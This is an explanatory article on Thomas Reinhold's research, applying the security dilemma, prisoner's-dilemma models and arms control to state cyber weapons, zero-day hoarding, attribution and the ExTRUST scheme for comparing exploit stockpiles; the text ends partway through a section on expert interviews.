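# Thomas Reinhold on the security dilemma and arms races in cyberspace and AI

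## Who Thomas Reinhold is and what the security dilemma says

Thomas Reinhold is a German computer scientist and peace researcher. He studies how states arm themselves for conflict in cyberspace (the world's computer networks and the data on them) and with artificial intelligence, and what agreements could limit this. An old problem of international politics, which political scientists call the security dilemma, underlies this work. States that arm for their own safety can make everyone less safe, including themselves.

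Thomas Reinhold studied computer science and psychology in Chemnitz, according to *Dr. Thomas Reinhold (PostDoc)*, his staff page at PEASEC, a research group at the Technical University of Darmstadt. According to *Dr Thomas Reinhold*, from the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt (PRIF), he was a fellow of IFSH, a peace research institute in Hamburg, from 2010 to 2018. From 2015 to 2017 he also led the "Cyberpeace" campaign of FIfF, a German association of computer scientists for peace and social responsibility. He began doctoral work at Darmstadt under Christian Reuter in 2018 and received his doctorate in September 2023. That year he joined PRIF, in a group that applies natural science and engineering to arms control. Darmstadt now lists him as a former associate, but PRIF (2025) lists him as a co-author of its November 2025 survey of technology and arms control.

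Reinhold both studies and advocates disarmament. The FIfF campaign called on governments to renounce offensive strikes in cyberspace and abolish cyber weapons. The dissertation, *Towards a Peaceful Development of Cyberspace* (2023), sets out the campaign's demands at length, but its conclusion is the more modest one that a small and limited gain in security is better than none. All twelve papers collected in it have co-authors, and Reuter co-wrote ten of them. Reinhold's commitment to disarmament predates the dissertation. That does not make the arguments wrong, but it is a good reason to examine their premises separately from their conclusion.

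### The dilemma in Herz and Jervis

The political scientist John Herz coined the term "security dilemma", and described the mechanism in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). Herz starts from anarchy, which in this literature means only that no higher authority stands above the groups. Such groups have reason to fear attack, so each gathers power to escape the power of the others. This makes the others feel less secure, and they prepare for the worst. Their preparations give the first group more reason to fear than it had at the start, and so a "vicious circle of security and power accumulation" begins, even if no group is greedy.

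The British historian Herbert Butterfield developed a very similar idea at the same time. According to *To Put Oneself into the other Fellow's Place* (2008), an article on Herz, Butterfield saw no prospect that statesmen would overcome their mutual suspicion. If that were the whole truth, a theory of arms control would be of little use. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the American political scientist Robert Jervis therefore asked, "why are we not all dead?" He answered that the dilemma is more severe at some times than at others, and that the reasons can be identified.

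A householder who puts bars on the windows alarms nobody except burglars. States rarely have such harmless options. Britain before the First World War needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy of that size could also raid coasts, stop trade and cut off colonies. Germany therefore had something to fear from it whatever the British intended. (Germany's own fleet, Jervis adds, really was an instrument against Britain. The dilemma seldom comes in a pure form.)

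Jervis sets out the choice that states face with the help of two games. Each of two players either holds back (C, for "cooperate") or arms (D, for "defect"), and a pair of letters gives the outcome, with the player's own move first. In the Stag Hunt, which goes back to a story in Rousseau, hunters catch a stag only if none of them runs off after a rabbit. Every player ranks the outcomes

CC > DC > DD > CD.

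Mutual restraint is everyone's favourite, and a player has reason to arm only if the other seems likely to. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the order is

DC > CC > DD > CD.

Now arming is the better choice whatever the other player does, because each player prefers DC to CC and DD to CD. Two rational players who meet only once end up at DD, although both prefer CC. If they expect to meet repeatedly, restraint can become rational.

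CD, the outcome in which a state is disarmed while the other side is armed, drives the dilemma most strongly. A state that can survive being cheated has time to wait and see what its neighbour is doing. A state that a surprise attack could destroy will arm at the first ambiguous sign, and its neighbour will notice that it is arming.

### Two variables

How sharp the dilemma is depends above all, for Jervis, on two features of the weapons of the day.

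One is the **offence-defence balance**, which is whether attacking or defending is cheaper and easier. It depends partly on whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defence to offset each extra dollar its rival spends on forces for attack. Suppose the offset takes fifty cents. The state spends fifty cents, the rival responds with twenty-five, and the responses keep shrinking, so the two sides together spend less than two dollars. If the offset takes $1.50 instead, the responses are $1.50, $2.25, $3.38 and so on, growing without limit.

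The balance also depends on whether, with forces already in place, it is better to strike first or to absorb the other side's blow. If striking first wins wars, a crisis is dangerous in itself, because each government knows the other is making the same calculation. A mistaken belief that attack has the advantage can be as dangerous as a real advantage. Before 1914, European leaders remembered Bismarck's quick victories and thought attack was stronger than defense, but trenches and machine guns proved them wrong. Jervis argues that if they had known this, each side could have manned its own trenches without giving the other a new reason to strike.

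The other variable is **offence-defence distinguishability**: whether an observer can tell a state's defensive preparations from its offensive ones. When the two can be told apart, peaceful states can recognise one another, and a state that starts buying weapons for attack gives its neighbours warning. States could also agree to ban weapons that are useful mainly for attacking.

Delegates to the disarmament conferences between the world wars long disputed whether offensive weapons could be distinguished from defensive ones. The Spanish statesman Salvador de Madariaga thought that it depended on which end of the weapon one was looking at. The British foreign secretary, John Simon, replied that the lack of a fine line did not make every case doubtful. Jervis mostly sides with Simon, but his examples show how much depends on circumstances. A fort cannot be moved into another country, so it comes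 as close as anything to a purely defensive weapon. Yet in 1936 the German foreign minister expected that forts in the west would keep France out and give Germany more influence in Central Europe. Anti-aircraft missiles can be used only once enemy planes come within range, but Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without them. Weapons that depend on surprise, however, are almost always offensive.

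### Four cases

Together the two variables yield four possible worlds.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Observers cannot tell attack from defence** | Doubly dangerous: arms races are likely, and crises reward the first blow | A security dilemma, but a milder one: peaceful states can often be safe at the same time |
| **Observers can tell attack from defence** | No security dilemma, but aggression may succeed; purchases of attack weapons give warning | Doubly stable |

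Land warfare can illustrate all of them. If two neighbours have forts that can withstand any attack by the other, each can build as many as it likes without frightening the other. This is the doubly stable case. Jervis thinks Europe could have been in this position in the years before 1914 if its leaders had understood their own technology.

States usually keep field armies and mobile guns behind their forts. Defence is still stronger, but the guns could also support an invasion. Governments can therefore learn little about each other's intentions from the kind of weapons they buy, and have to judge by the quantity instead. Jervis regards this situation as the most common in history.

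Jervis uses a hypothetical example involving missile submarines to illustrate a world in which attack is stronger than defence but can be told apart from it. Heavy siege artillery is a simpler example. A state that only wants to hold its ground can usually manage with lighter guns, so buying heavy ones suggests that a neighbour plans to attack. But if those guns can break the forts quickly, the warning may come too late.

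The tank illustrates the doubly dangerous case, though imperfectly. In 1940 German tanks broke through the Ardennes and opened the way to the conquest of France. A properly concentrated French armoured reserve would have been the best means of cutting them off. When both sides hold tanks for such purposes, and moving first with them is an advantage, a neighbour who counts the tanks cannot tell whether an army means to invade or to drive out an invader. The example is imperfect because France needed tanks only because Germany had them, whereas Germany needed them in any case to get through the French lines.

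This case, in which attack is both stronger than defence and indistinguishable from it, is the worst because a cautious state has no safe way to hold back. If defence were stronger, the state could answer a suspicious build-up with a smaller one and wait. If attack were recognisable, it could hold off until its neighbour started buying offensive weapons, and prove its own good faith by not buying them. But here defence alone costs too much, so the peaceful state buys what an aggressor would buy, and its neighbour cannot rule out that it is preparing to attack. Because striking first brings such a large advantage, it is too dangerous for either state to wait for better evidence.

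Europe before 1914 comes closest to this description, though no historical period fits it completely. Jervis admits that the theory cannot easily explain how the same powers got through several earlier crises without a war. Reinhold describes cyber weapons as secret, cheap and hard to tell from defensive tools, which puts them closer to this corner of the table than to any other.

The security dilemma also explains only conflict between states that would be content to be left alone. If two states each want what the other has, their conflict is an ordinary one, and reassurance will not end it. In *The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis*, the historian Francis Gavin recalls being stunned to find Jervis arguing, in a later article, that the security dilemma had not caused the Cold War. If the most famous arms race of the last century did not come from a security dilemma, then an arms race is not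 by itself evidence of one, and we also need to know what the states involved want.

### Arms control and the vocabulary of cyber weapons

**Arms control** means agreed limits on developing, holding, trading or using weapons, with the aim of making war less likely. It does not have to mean disarmament. Reinhold and Reuter point out that a treaty may even set limits above what the parties own, so that both can build up to a balance without fearing a hidden build-up later.

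**Verification** is how the parties to an agreement check whether the others are keeping it. For instance, the treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their intermediate-range missiles, signed in 1987 and in force from 1988, provided for on-site inspections. Such checks reduce the danger of CD, the outcome that states fear most, because a state that discovers cheating early still has time to respond.

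States use **confidence-building measures** to reduce mistrust of each other without limiting weapons. They exchange information and keep up contacts, such as an emergency line between capitals.

**Deterrence** is another means to the same end, in which a state tries to prevent an attack by threatening a response that would harm the attacker more than the attack would benefit it. Nuclear weapons are the standard example. No state can defend its cities against them, but Jervis observes that because the attacker would perish too, the effect resembles that of a world in which defence has the advantage.

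In computer security, a **vulnerability** is a flaw in software or hardware, and an **exploit** is a tool that uses the flaw to break in. A **zero-day** is a vulnerability that the product's maker does not yet know about and so has not fixed. Much of this technology is **dual use**, meaning it serves both civilian and military purposes.

**Attribution** means establishing who carried out a cyberattack. Attackers often work through hijacked computers, so the machine from which an attack arrives may belong to another victim. Sven Herpig and Reinhold argue that attribution requires intelligence findings and a judgement about who stood to gain, as well as technical traces. This is a problem for deterrence in cyberspace, because a threat of retaliation only works if the attacker can be identified.

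### Reinhold's thesis

The mechanism Herz and Jervis describe is easy to recognise in Reinhold's work. In a chapter on arms control, Reinhold and Reuter take the term "double contingency" from the sociologists Talcott Parsons and Niklas Luhmann. They apply it to states that must each act on what they can see of the other from outside, without fully knowing its intentions. A new and poorly understood technology makes this worse because governments expect the most dystopian scenarios and prepare for them, which is very close to the circle Herz described.

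Matthias Schulze and Reinhold instead use the Prisoner's Dilemma to model governments that keep vulnerabilities secret. In their model, a state gains an advantage if it hoards vulnerabilities while the other discloses them, so states are driven by temptation as well as fear, whereas Herz's security dilemma requires only fear.

Reinhold argues that secrecy, cheap tools and the blurred line between attack and defence push states into arms races from which none of them gains, and that verifiable arms control is the remedy. The passages central to this argument use the terms "double contingency", "prisoner's dilemma" and "arms race", so "security dilemma" is a reader's term for what they describe. The term fits to the extent that these states arm out of fear.

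## 2010 to 2019: why states build up cyber weapons in secret

In June 2010 a malicious program known as Stuxnet came to light on the control computers of a uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran. For several years it had secretly changed settings in the software that ran the plant's centrifuges, wrecking some of them. The plant had no connection to the internet, and the program's makers must have known in detail how the plant was built, which suggested that a government was behind it. Press reports later revealed that the United States and Israel had built Stuxnet together.

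Reinhold and Christian Reuter write that governments have increasingly seen cyberspace as a military domain since Stuxnet was discovered, if not earlier. Attackers with presumed links to Russia had already blocked Estonian websites in 2007 and Georgian ones in 2008. Stuxnet showed that software could destroy machinery in another country, and that some governments were prepared to use it that way.

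Reinhold and Reuter use figures from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, which counted 47 states with military cyber programmes in 2013, ten of them with an openly offensive purpose. A 2015 Wall Street Journal survey found at least 29 governments with units for offensive cyber operations and more than 60 countries developing cyber weapons. The newspaper included intelligence services, however, so its figure of 29 is not comparable with the institute's ten and does not prove that the number tripled in two years.

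### Secrecy and the worst case

States say very little about their cyber weapons because discovery can make them useless. A state can parade a missile and still fire it later, but a zero-day exploit may stop working once a victim discovers it, because the manufacturer can then repair the flaw. Reinhold and Reuter called cyber weapons "one-shot weapons" for this reason in 2019. In *Arms Control and Its Applicability to Cyberspace* (2024), a revised version of their 2019 chapter, they apply the term especially to zero-day exploits. They add that such tools work best when an attacker plants them in the target system in advance and leaves them there until needed.

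Even the narrower claim is a little too strong, because covert use does not necessarily reveal an exploit and a patch does not disarm it at once. The National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, allegedly used the EternalBlue exploit for more than five years before it was stolen. Two months after Microsoft issued a patch, EternalBlue still worked on many computers whose owners had not installed it. A zero-day exploit becomes less effective gradually, as owners update their machines. The motive for secrecy remains, since the targets that matter most to an army are probably among the first to be updated.

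Secrecy deepens the double contingency that Reinhold and Reuter describe, in which each side must act without knowing what the other intends. A government can use satellites to count the tanks in a neighbour's new division, but it has no similar way to measure a new cyber command. In 2017 Germany gathered its military computer units into a new organisation with 13,800 posts, but the unit trained to break into foreign systems had begun with about 60 people and gained only 20 posts in the reform. A foreign observer who knew only the total would have badly misjudged the size of that unit.

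Governments also lack an agreed way to classify cyber weapons or estimate the damage they could do. According to Reinhold and Reuter, this contributes to the build-up, because states cannot agree on a balance of forces without a way to describe it.

Double contingency does not by itself make states arm. Two strangers on a narrow path are in the same position, and they usually pass without conflict. To explain the build-up, one must also assume that governments expect the worst and prepare for it. Reinhold and Reuter offer rather little evidence for this assumption. They point to political debates about striking back at hackers and to the persistent fear that a military cyberattack could shut down power or water supplies. In the 2019 version, they said that no empirical studies suggested such incidents were likely, but they left this sentence out of the 2024 version. Yet their own list of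 incidents includes a 2015 attack on Ukraine's energy companies that left about 700,000 residents without power for several hours. The fear therefore had some basis, though a blackout of a few hours is much less severe than the catastrophe governments were preparing for.

### What a cyber weapon costs

In a 2022 chapter, Reinhold and Reuter argue that offensive cyber capabilities empower new actors because they cost little compared with traditional armaments. Their example is North Korea, which they hold responsible for attacks on a Sony subsidiary, banks in Bangladesh and cryptocurrency marketplaces. If they are right, governments have more possible attackers to fear than if only rich states could afford these weapons.

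The same two authors also say that Stuxnet's high development cost was one reason to suspect a government behind it. FIfF, the association of computer scientists behind the Cyberpeace campaign, gives the expense of cyber weapons as a reason to outlaw them. It argues that armies and secret services spend vast amounts on analysing systems and buying knowledge of their flaws.

These statements can all be true because they concern different things. Blocking a website is cheap, sabotaging a particular centrifuge is expensive, and copying a finished tool costs almost nothing. Cyber weapons are cheap for poor states partly because rich states build them and then lose them. For example, WannaCry, the destructive program of 2017 that Reinhold and Reuter list as presumably North Korean, used EternalBlue, which the NSA had acquired and then lost.

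In *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, Slayton (2017), a scholar of technology at Cornell University, argues that attackers do not have the advantage in cyberspace as a whole. Slayton compares the benefits of attacking and defending, each less its cost, and finds that the balance depends on who is trying to do what to whom. Attackers do have one general advantage. If both sides hunt for flaws scattered at random through a large system, the defenders are unlikely to find all of them before the attackers find one. But defenders have full access to their own systems and can scan and update them continually, and software companies can remove common errors before they sell a product. Slayton blames most failures of defence on bad management.

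Physical sabotage is much harder than stealing data. To disturb the centrifuges unnoticed, the makers of Stuxnet had to know how Iranian engineers controlled the pressure inside them. Engineers often pass on such knowledge without writing it down, so getting it takes human spies. Slayton concludes that Stuxnet probably cost the United States and Israel far more than it cost Iran, and that it delayed the Iranian nuclear programme by less than three months. In *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?*, the longer study behind this argument, Slayton therefore insists on counting what an operation is worth to each side as well as what it costs. Both sides valued Iran's programme so highly that even an expensive attack could seem worthwhile.

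In *Cult of the Cyber Offensive*, Smythe likewise argues that the skills needed to degrade an opponent's systems favour the defender, and that American officials overlook this because they confuse degrading systems with espionage and mere disruption. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), a literature review, finds that scholars lean towards the view that attackers have the advantage but have reached no consensus.

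Slayton's objection refutes any general claim that attack is cheap, but it is less effective against a claim about what governments believe. Jervis had already used the example of 1914 to show that a mistaken belief in the advantage of attack can be as dangerous as a real advantage, and the belief that Slayton and Smythe criticise is widespread among policymakers.

### Tools that serve both sides

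Reinhold's case depends more on distinguishability than on the offence-defence balance. Defenders have to study methods of attack and look for weak points, which also makes them better at attacking. Reinhold and Reuter see no sensible technical line between defence and offence, so a state's promise to confine itself to defence is only a declaration. Software for spying is also hard to tell from software for sabotage. Both break into a computer in much the same way and differ mainly in the payload, the part of the program that then copies files or wipes them.

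"Active defence" makes defence even harder to distinguish from attack. Under this policy, which NATO's cyber defence centre and the German armed forces have considered, a state under attack breaks into the attacker's computers and disables them. To do this quickly, it needs to know in advance which systems a possible enemy uses, down to the software version, and it may have to enter them in peacetime to find out. It also needs a supply of unrepaired software flaws. In 2018 the United States went further with a strategy called "defend forward", which keeps its cyber forces constantly active in foreign networks to spot attacks early. A government that finds such an intruder in its own network cannot tell whether the intruder is watching for attacks or preparing one.

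Slayton agrees that an adversary can easily mistake defensive spying for preparation to attack, because the two use the same techniques for different purposes. If Slayton is also right about the costs, sabotage on the scale of Stuxnet belongs in the less dangerous of Jervis's two cases in which observers cannot tell attack from defence. Peaceful states could then often be safe at the same time. Data theft costs less and is harder to stop, but it seldom threatens a state's survival, and Jervis's states armed so hastily because they feared a fatal surprise attack.

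Some precautions in cyberspace, such as installing updates, keeping backups and disconnecting a network, are clearly defensive and alarm nobody. Reporting a security flaw to the manufacturer is an even better sign of peaceful intent, because the state gives up a means of attack. But a government cannot easily prove that it has reported every flaw it knows.

### The WannaCry paper

Matthias Schulze and Reinhold examined this problem in *Wannacry About the Tragedy of the Commons?* (2018). A well-meaning researcher who finds a flaw usually tells the manufacturer, who then has up to six months to fix it before it becomes public. An intelligence service that finds the same flaw may prefer to keep it for its own operations. Schulze and Reinhold, who use the term "security dilemma" themselves, describe how one state's arming frightens another into arming too, and say that the same logic applies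 to hoarding zero-day exploits.

Their model is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two states, A and B, each decide whether to disclose the flaws they find or hoard them. The numbers come from the paper, with A's result first, and only rank the outcomes from 3 (best) to 0 (worst).

| | B discloses | B hoards |
|---|---|---|
| **A discloses** | 2 / 2 | 0 / 3 |
| **A hoards** | 3 / 0 | 1 / 1 |

A does better by hoarding, whatever B does. If B discloses, A gets 3 by hoarding instead of 2, and if B hoards, A gets 1 instead of 0. The same holds for B, so both hoard and get 1 each, although they would get 2 each if both disclosed. Everyone else who uses the software still has the unrepaired flaws.

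EternalBlue shows how much harm this can do. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers stole the exploit, which worked on most versions of Windows, in late 2016 or early 2017. The NSA warned Microsoft, which released a patch in March 2017, and the group published the exploit in April. In May WannaCry encrypted files on some 230,000 computers in more than 150 countries and demanded ransom. English hospitals had to cancel thousands of appointments and operations, and one estimate put the total loss at up to $4 billion. In June a second program, NotPetya, used the same flaw for sabotage, and the American delivery company FedEx lost $300 million through a subsidiary.

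These losses cast some doubt on the payoffs in the table. The model assumes a state does best when it hoards and the other side discloses. But both sides use Windows, so a flaw that A hoards leaves A's own hospitals and companies exposed. If a government expects the harm from that exposure to outweigh the value of the intelligence, it will prefer mutual disclosure to hoarding alone. The game then becomes a Stag Hunt, provided each state would still hoard if the other did, and reassurance could be enough to bring about mutual disclosure. Schulze and Reinhold treat the payoffs as something policy can change. They do not show that governments rank the outcomes in the table's order, and they admit such models simplify a good deal.

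### Playing the game again

States meet more than once, and a state that expects to need the other's cooperation tomorrow has a reason not to cheat today. Schulze and Reinhold discuss this without calculating it, but a small illustration shows what is at stake. Treat the ranks in the table as points that a state can add up. Let *w*, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight that a state gives to the next round compared with the present one. Suppose that the other side discloses until it notices cheating and then hoards for ever. Steady disclosure earns

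2 + 2*w* + 2*w*² + … = 2 / (1 − *w*).

A state that hoards gets 3 in the present round and 1 in every later one, for a weighted total of 3 + *w* / (1 − *w*), where *w* is how much the state cares about each round relative to the one before. Disclosure does at least as well if *w* is ½ or more.

Now suppose that the other side notices hoarding only with probability *q* in each round. Until then the cheat goes on collecting 3 points, and cooperation holds only if

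*w* ≥ 1 / (1 + *q*).

If detection is certain (*q* = 1), *w* must be at least ½, as before. If the chance of detection is one in ten, *w* must be at least 0.91, and this minimum approaches 1 as the chance approaches zero. Secrecy protects a zero-day exploit, but it also prevents the detection that rivals would need in order to agree to give it up.

Detecting cheating is only part of what Schulze and Reinhold, following the political scientists Robert Axelrod and Robert Keohane, call the sanctioning problem. The injured state must also be able to direct its punishment at the state that cheated. In the model, it punishes by hoarding software flaws in turn, but leaving a flaw open in widely used software also endangers friendly states, bystanders and its own citizens. The problem gets worse with more than two players.

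The paper suggests several ways out. Partners could share their knowledge of flaws through computer emergency response teams, the offices that already exchange warnings about attacks, and leave outsiders to wait for the public repair. Staying outside would then have a price. States could also set legal limits on how long an agency may keep a flaw to itself. The authors concede that somebody would have to verify this, which brings back the problem of detection. (Reinhold later worked on a technical answer, a system called ExTRUST for comparing secret stockpiles.)

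Other proposals do not require inspecting anyone's stockpile. Governments and companies could jointly buy up all the flaws on the market. They would have to pay well, since brokers were paying up to $1.5 million for a certain kind of exploit when Apple was offering at most $200,000. They would still miss the flaws that an agency's own staff had found. Software companies could also be required to buy certificates for the flaws in their products, as factories do for carbon emissions, which would give them a reason to write better software. At a minimum, a state that has part of its stockpile stolen should tell the manufacturer. The NSA did so in 2017, and Microsoft had a patch ready two months before WannaCry, but the attack still did enormous damage, so this minimum rule is not enough.

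### Whether this is an arms race

EternalBlue is good evidence that hoarding software flaws is dangerous, but it is weak evidence about why states hoard them. In an arms race, states arm because of each other. The NSA used EternalBlue to gather foreign intelligence, and the exploit would have been useful for that even if no other state had kept any flaws secret.

Craig and Valeriano (2016), in *Conceptualising Cyber Arms Races*, complained that the many claims about a cyber arms race lacked careful evidence. They tested the claims on two pairs of states, the United States with Iran and North Korea with South Korea. In each pair, they looked for an abnormally fast build-up on both sides and for signs that the two states were competing with each other. Since nobody can count another state's malware, they used budgets, staff numbers and similar indicators.

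The budget of US Cyber Command, the American military's organisation for cyber operations, rose from $124 million in 2010 to $447 million in 2014, while total American defence spending fell. Iran's cyber security budget grew from $3.4 million in 2013 to $19.8 million in 2015. South Korea founded a cyber warfare unit of about 200 people in 2010, explicitly because of the North, and two years later called for 1,000. The information on North Korea comes from defectors and South Korean news reports, which may exaggerate. According to them, the number of North Korean hackers had grown twelvefold since 2009.

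Craig and Valeriano conclude that both pairs of states were in an arms race, but they accept that they cannot prove that one state's build-up caused the other's. The United States may have been arming at least as much against Russia and China as against Iran, and domestic politics may have influenced the build-up in every state. Their study therefore supports Reinhold's talk of an arms race, though two states' budgets might rise together for separate reasons.

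It is harder to tell whether a security dilemma caused these races. Craig and Valeriano think that mutual insecurity drove the American-Iranian race, which they trace to Stuxnet. Iran created a Supreme Council of Cyberspace in March 2012. That August it attacked the Saudi oil company Aramco with a program called Shamoon, which deleted data on about 30,000 computers. American officials grew alarmed, and the largest increases in the American budgets came after that year. But Iran was responding to an actual attack, whereas a state in Herz's account mistakes a neighbour's precautions for a threat. The American reaction to Iran's new forces fits the theory better, although by then Iran had carried out attacks of its own.

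The study also qualifies the claim that observers cannot tell attack from defence. Craig and Valeriano could roughly separate the two in the United States by comparing the budget of a civilian agency that protects networks with that of Cyber Command. Observers can therefore learn something from organisations and their budgets that they cannot learn from the code, at least in a country that publishes this information, which North Korea does not.

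In Korea the fear was largely on the South's side. The North started ten of the eleven cyber incidents between the two states that the authors list for 2001 to 2011, and they judge that it acted more from aggression than from fear. They think confidence-building measures might end the race between the United States and Iran, but they do not expect them to work with North Korea. In their view, this leaves the South little choice but to keep building up its forces.

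## 2019 to 2023: arms control in place of deterrence

A state that cannot trust its rival to hold back may try to deter it instead. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union could count most of each other's missiles, and neither could expect to launch one without being identified. Each also kept enough weapons safe from a first strike to destroy the attacker afterwards, so the threat of retaliation was easy to believe.

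Cyber weapons offer little of this, partly because an exploit shown to an opponent may soon stop working. In *Überschätzte Cyber-Abschreckung* ("Overrated Cyber Deterrence"), Matthias Schulze (2019), Reinhold's co-author on the WannaCry paper, argues that a threat of digital retaliation is more likely to fail than a nuclear one because a state has trouble identifying the attacker, demonstrating its own abilities, controlling their effects and making the threat credible.

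Reinhold's own statements are narrower. In the dissertation, Reinhold and Christian Reuter mention nuclear deterrence only in passing and do not treat it as a mistake. They are more critical of "hacking back", the counter-intrusion involved in active defence. In *Digitale Gegenangriffe* ("Digital Counterattacks"), Reinhold and Schulze (2017) weigh possible benefits, such as securing evidence, against problems of attribution, escalation, effectiveness, the cost of cyber arsenals and the signal to other countries. By 2023 Reinhold and Reuter were calling hack-backs "not very effective" against an attack in progress. They add that this weakness gives even a defensively minded state another reason to break into foreign networks in peacetime.

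A general preference for arms control over deterrence is thus a reader's inference from these passages. The failure of deterrence alone does not imply that preference, since Schulze recommends better defences and more robust systems.

### Punishing the right state

In August 2017, malicious software was found in the industrial control systems of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The attackers apparently meant to cause explosions, and only a programming mistake stopped them. Reinhold and Reuter use the case to show how a response could go wrong. Investigators blamed Iran because of earlier attacks and the hostility between the two countries, although China, Russia and Israel also had the necessary skills. Saudi Arabia reportedly feared a second attempt and had to decide quickly how to respond. It had few official channels to Tehran, where a crowd had attacked its embassy in 2016.

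In October 2020 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on a Russian government research institute over the same malware. If Saudi Arabia had struck Iran in the autumn of 2017, it might well have punished the wrong country.

A government may know who attacked it but be unable to prove it. Sven Herpig and Reinhold point out that a government often has to convince its own public and its allies before it can respond forcefully. The best evidence may come from spies or intercepted messages, and publishing it can expose the source and teach the attacker how to avoid detection.

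Attribution is still possible despite these difficulties, and Reinhold criticises experts who continue to say it isn't. Delay matters most when a government wants to stop an attack in progress. Schulze (2017), in *Hacking back?*, argues that in practice nobody can identify the attacker fast enough to do this. Delay weakens a threat of later punishment less. The Treasury took three years to act against the Russian institute, but a government that expects to be exposed in three years still has something to lose. The attribution problem is therefore a strong argument against hacking back, but a weaker one against deterrence in general.

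### The case for persistent engagement

Some American strategists agree that deterrence fails in cyberspace and conclude that states should be more active there. Michael Fischerkeller and Richard Harknett made this case in *Deterrence Is Not a Credible Strategy for Cyberspace* (2017). They argue that connected networks keep rival states in constant contact. Most attackers steal designs, money and data through many small operations rather than launching one large strike that a threat might have prevented. Each operation is too minor to justify a war, but the gains add up. In their view, a state that waits for an attack serious enough to punish will slowly lose, so it should operate against its rivals continuously to find their operations early and disrupt them. Advocates call this persistent engagement, and it underlies the American "defend forward" strategy of 2018.

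This argument avoids most of the objections to deterrence because it does not require a state to display its arsenal or make a believable threat. If a team exposes a rival's malware, the rival loses a tool even if no one can publicly prove who wrote it.

Still, the owner of a network that such a team enters cannot easily tell whether the team is there to observe or to sabotage. In later work, Fischerkeller and Harknett expect rivals to develop tacit limits through repeated contact. That may happen between states that know each other's habits well, but each side has to recognise what the other is doing, and secrecy and false trails make this hard. Reinhold and Reuter also warn that intrusions can accidentally disrupt civilian systems.

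### ExTRUST

States could instead agree to keep fewer exploits, but no state wants to show a rival its list of undisclosed software flaws. *EXTRUST* (Reinhold, Kuehn and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way to compare such lists without revealing them. Each state learns only which of its own entries another participant also holds.

A state first describes each flaw in a standard form, giving the type of weakness, the affected product and the name of the faulty function in the program. A hash function then turns this description into a string of fixed length. The same description always produces the same string, but nobody can calculate the description directly from the string.

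The team's first prototype stored these strings on a blockchain, a shared record that every participant has a copy of. Any participant could check it for duplicates at any time. But a state could also invent plausible descriptions, hash them and search its own copy for the results without the others noticing. The final design therefore uses multi-party computation, a cryptographic method that lets several parties calculate a result together without seeing each other's inputs.

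All lists in this joint calculation have the same length. A state with fewer flaws to list fills the remaining entries with random dummies to hide how many it has. Each state chooses two random keys for every entry on its list, one for "no match" and one for "match". The calculation compares the lists and publishes one of the two keys for each entry. Everyone can see the published keys, but only the state that chose a key knows which result it stands for.

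Suppose state A holds flaws in a mail server, a router and a phone. State B holds the same router flaw and another in a database, and adds one dummy. The example uses two-digit keys, though real ones have 256 bits.

| State and entry | Key for "no match" | Key for "match" | Published key |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: mail server | 41 | 77 | 41 |
| A: router | 58 | 13 | 13 |
| A: phone | 26 | 90 | 26 |
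| B: router | 35 | 62 | 62 |
| B: database | 84 | 19 | 84 |
| B: dummy | 07 | 53 | 07 |

A recognises 13, so it learns that B knows the router flaw. It does not learn about the database flaw, or even whether B's other entries are real. B learns nothing about the mail server or the phone. If more states took part, A would know only that another state had the router flaw, not which one.

Reinhold and colleagues expect a match to make disclosure more attractive. A's exploit is now less reliable, because B may already have protected its own routers, and A's routers are exposed to B. Either state can report the flaw to the manufacturer without trusting the other, and once owners install the repair, the exploit stops working for both. In the prisoner's dilemma of hoarding, by contrast, a state that disclosed alone gave up a weapon while its rival kept one.

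The team estimated the running time with a random calculation of the same size as the real one, on five servers with the delays of a long-distance connection. Five states with 500 entries each would need about 31 minutes, and fifteen states with 1,000 entries each would need a little over eight hours. These figures are approximate because the paper gives two different sets of list lengths. Speed is not a serious obstacle, since states would run the comparison daily or weekly at most.

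The political limits are more serious. Flaws that only one state knows stay hidden, and these are probably its most valuable ones. After a match, disclosure is still voluntary, and A may prefer to keep the router exploit for use against a third country that does not know the flaw. If several states take part, A also cannot tell whether the match came from an enemy or a close ally. ExTRUST also cannot check that a state has entered every exploit it holds, so a state that leaves out its best ones runs no greater risk of detection than before.

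The system may also miss a match because two experts describe the same flaw differently. The team accepts this risk because false matches would do more damage to states' confidence, but it has not tested how often independent experts produce the same description. A state could also enter guesses to find out what others know. Guessing is slower with the joint calculation than it was with the blockchain, because the other participants have to take part in every comparison, but the calculation does not check that a state really possesses the flaws it enters.

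The system's potential depends on how often two parties find the same flaw, and published estimates differ. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation studied about 200 zero-day exploits in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017) and estimated that outsiders discover 5.7 per cent of such a stockpile within a year. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris examined more than 4,300 vulnerabilities in *Taking Stock* (2017) and found that 15 to 20 per cent had at least two independent discoverers within a year. Neither study measured the overlap between two states' secret lists. If that overlap were similar, a stockpile of 100 flaws would yield between 6 and 20 candidates for disclosure in a year, leaving 80 or more secret.

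### Proving non-involvement

To reduce the risk of retaliating against the wrong state, Reinhold and Reuter also suggest that each state record every connection between its military and intelligence networks and the outside world. The record would contain the time, the amount of data and the network addresses at both ends, but not the content. Cryptographic signatures would reveal any later change. A state accused of an attack could then release the relevant part to show that these networks had no contact with the attacking computer, with the addresses shortened to hide individual machines. The records would have to go back months, since by one security company's count attackers in 2019 went unnoticed for 56 days on average. Iran could have used such records in 2017, but Saudi Arabia would still have had to believe that Iran had recorded all the relevant networks and had not hired outsiders.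 Reinhold and Reuter acknowledge both loopholes. The system therefore works best when the accused state already has some credibility, which makes it least effective between enemies, although they need it most.

### What the experts said

Reinhold, Helene Pleil and Reuter asked ten experts from Germany, the United States and Switzerland what hinders cyber arms control. They held the interviews online in December 2021 and January 2022, using a loose list of questions. They sorted the answers into categories drawn mainly from earlier literature.

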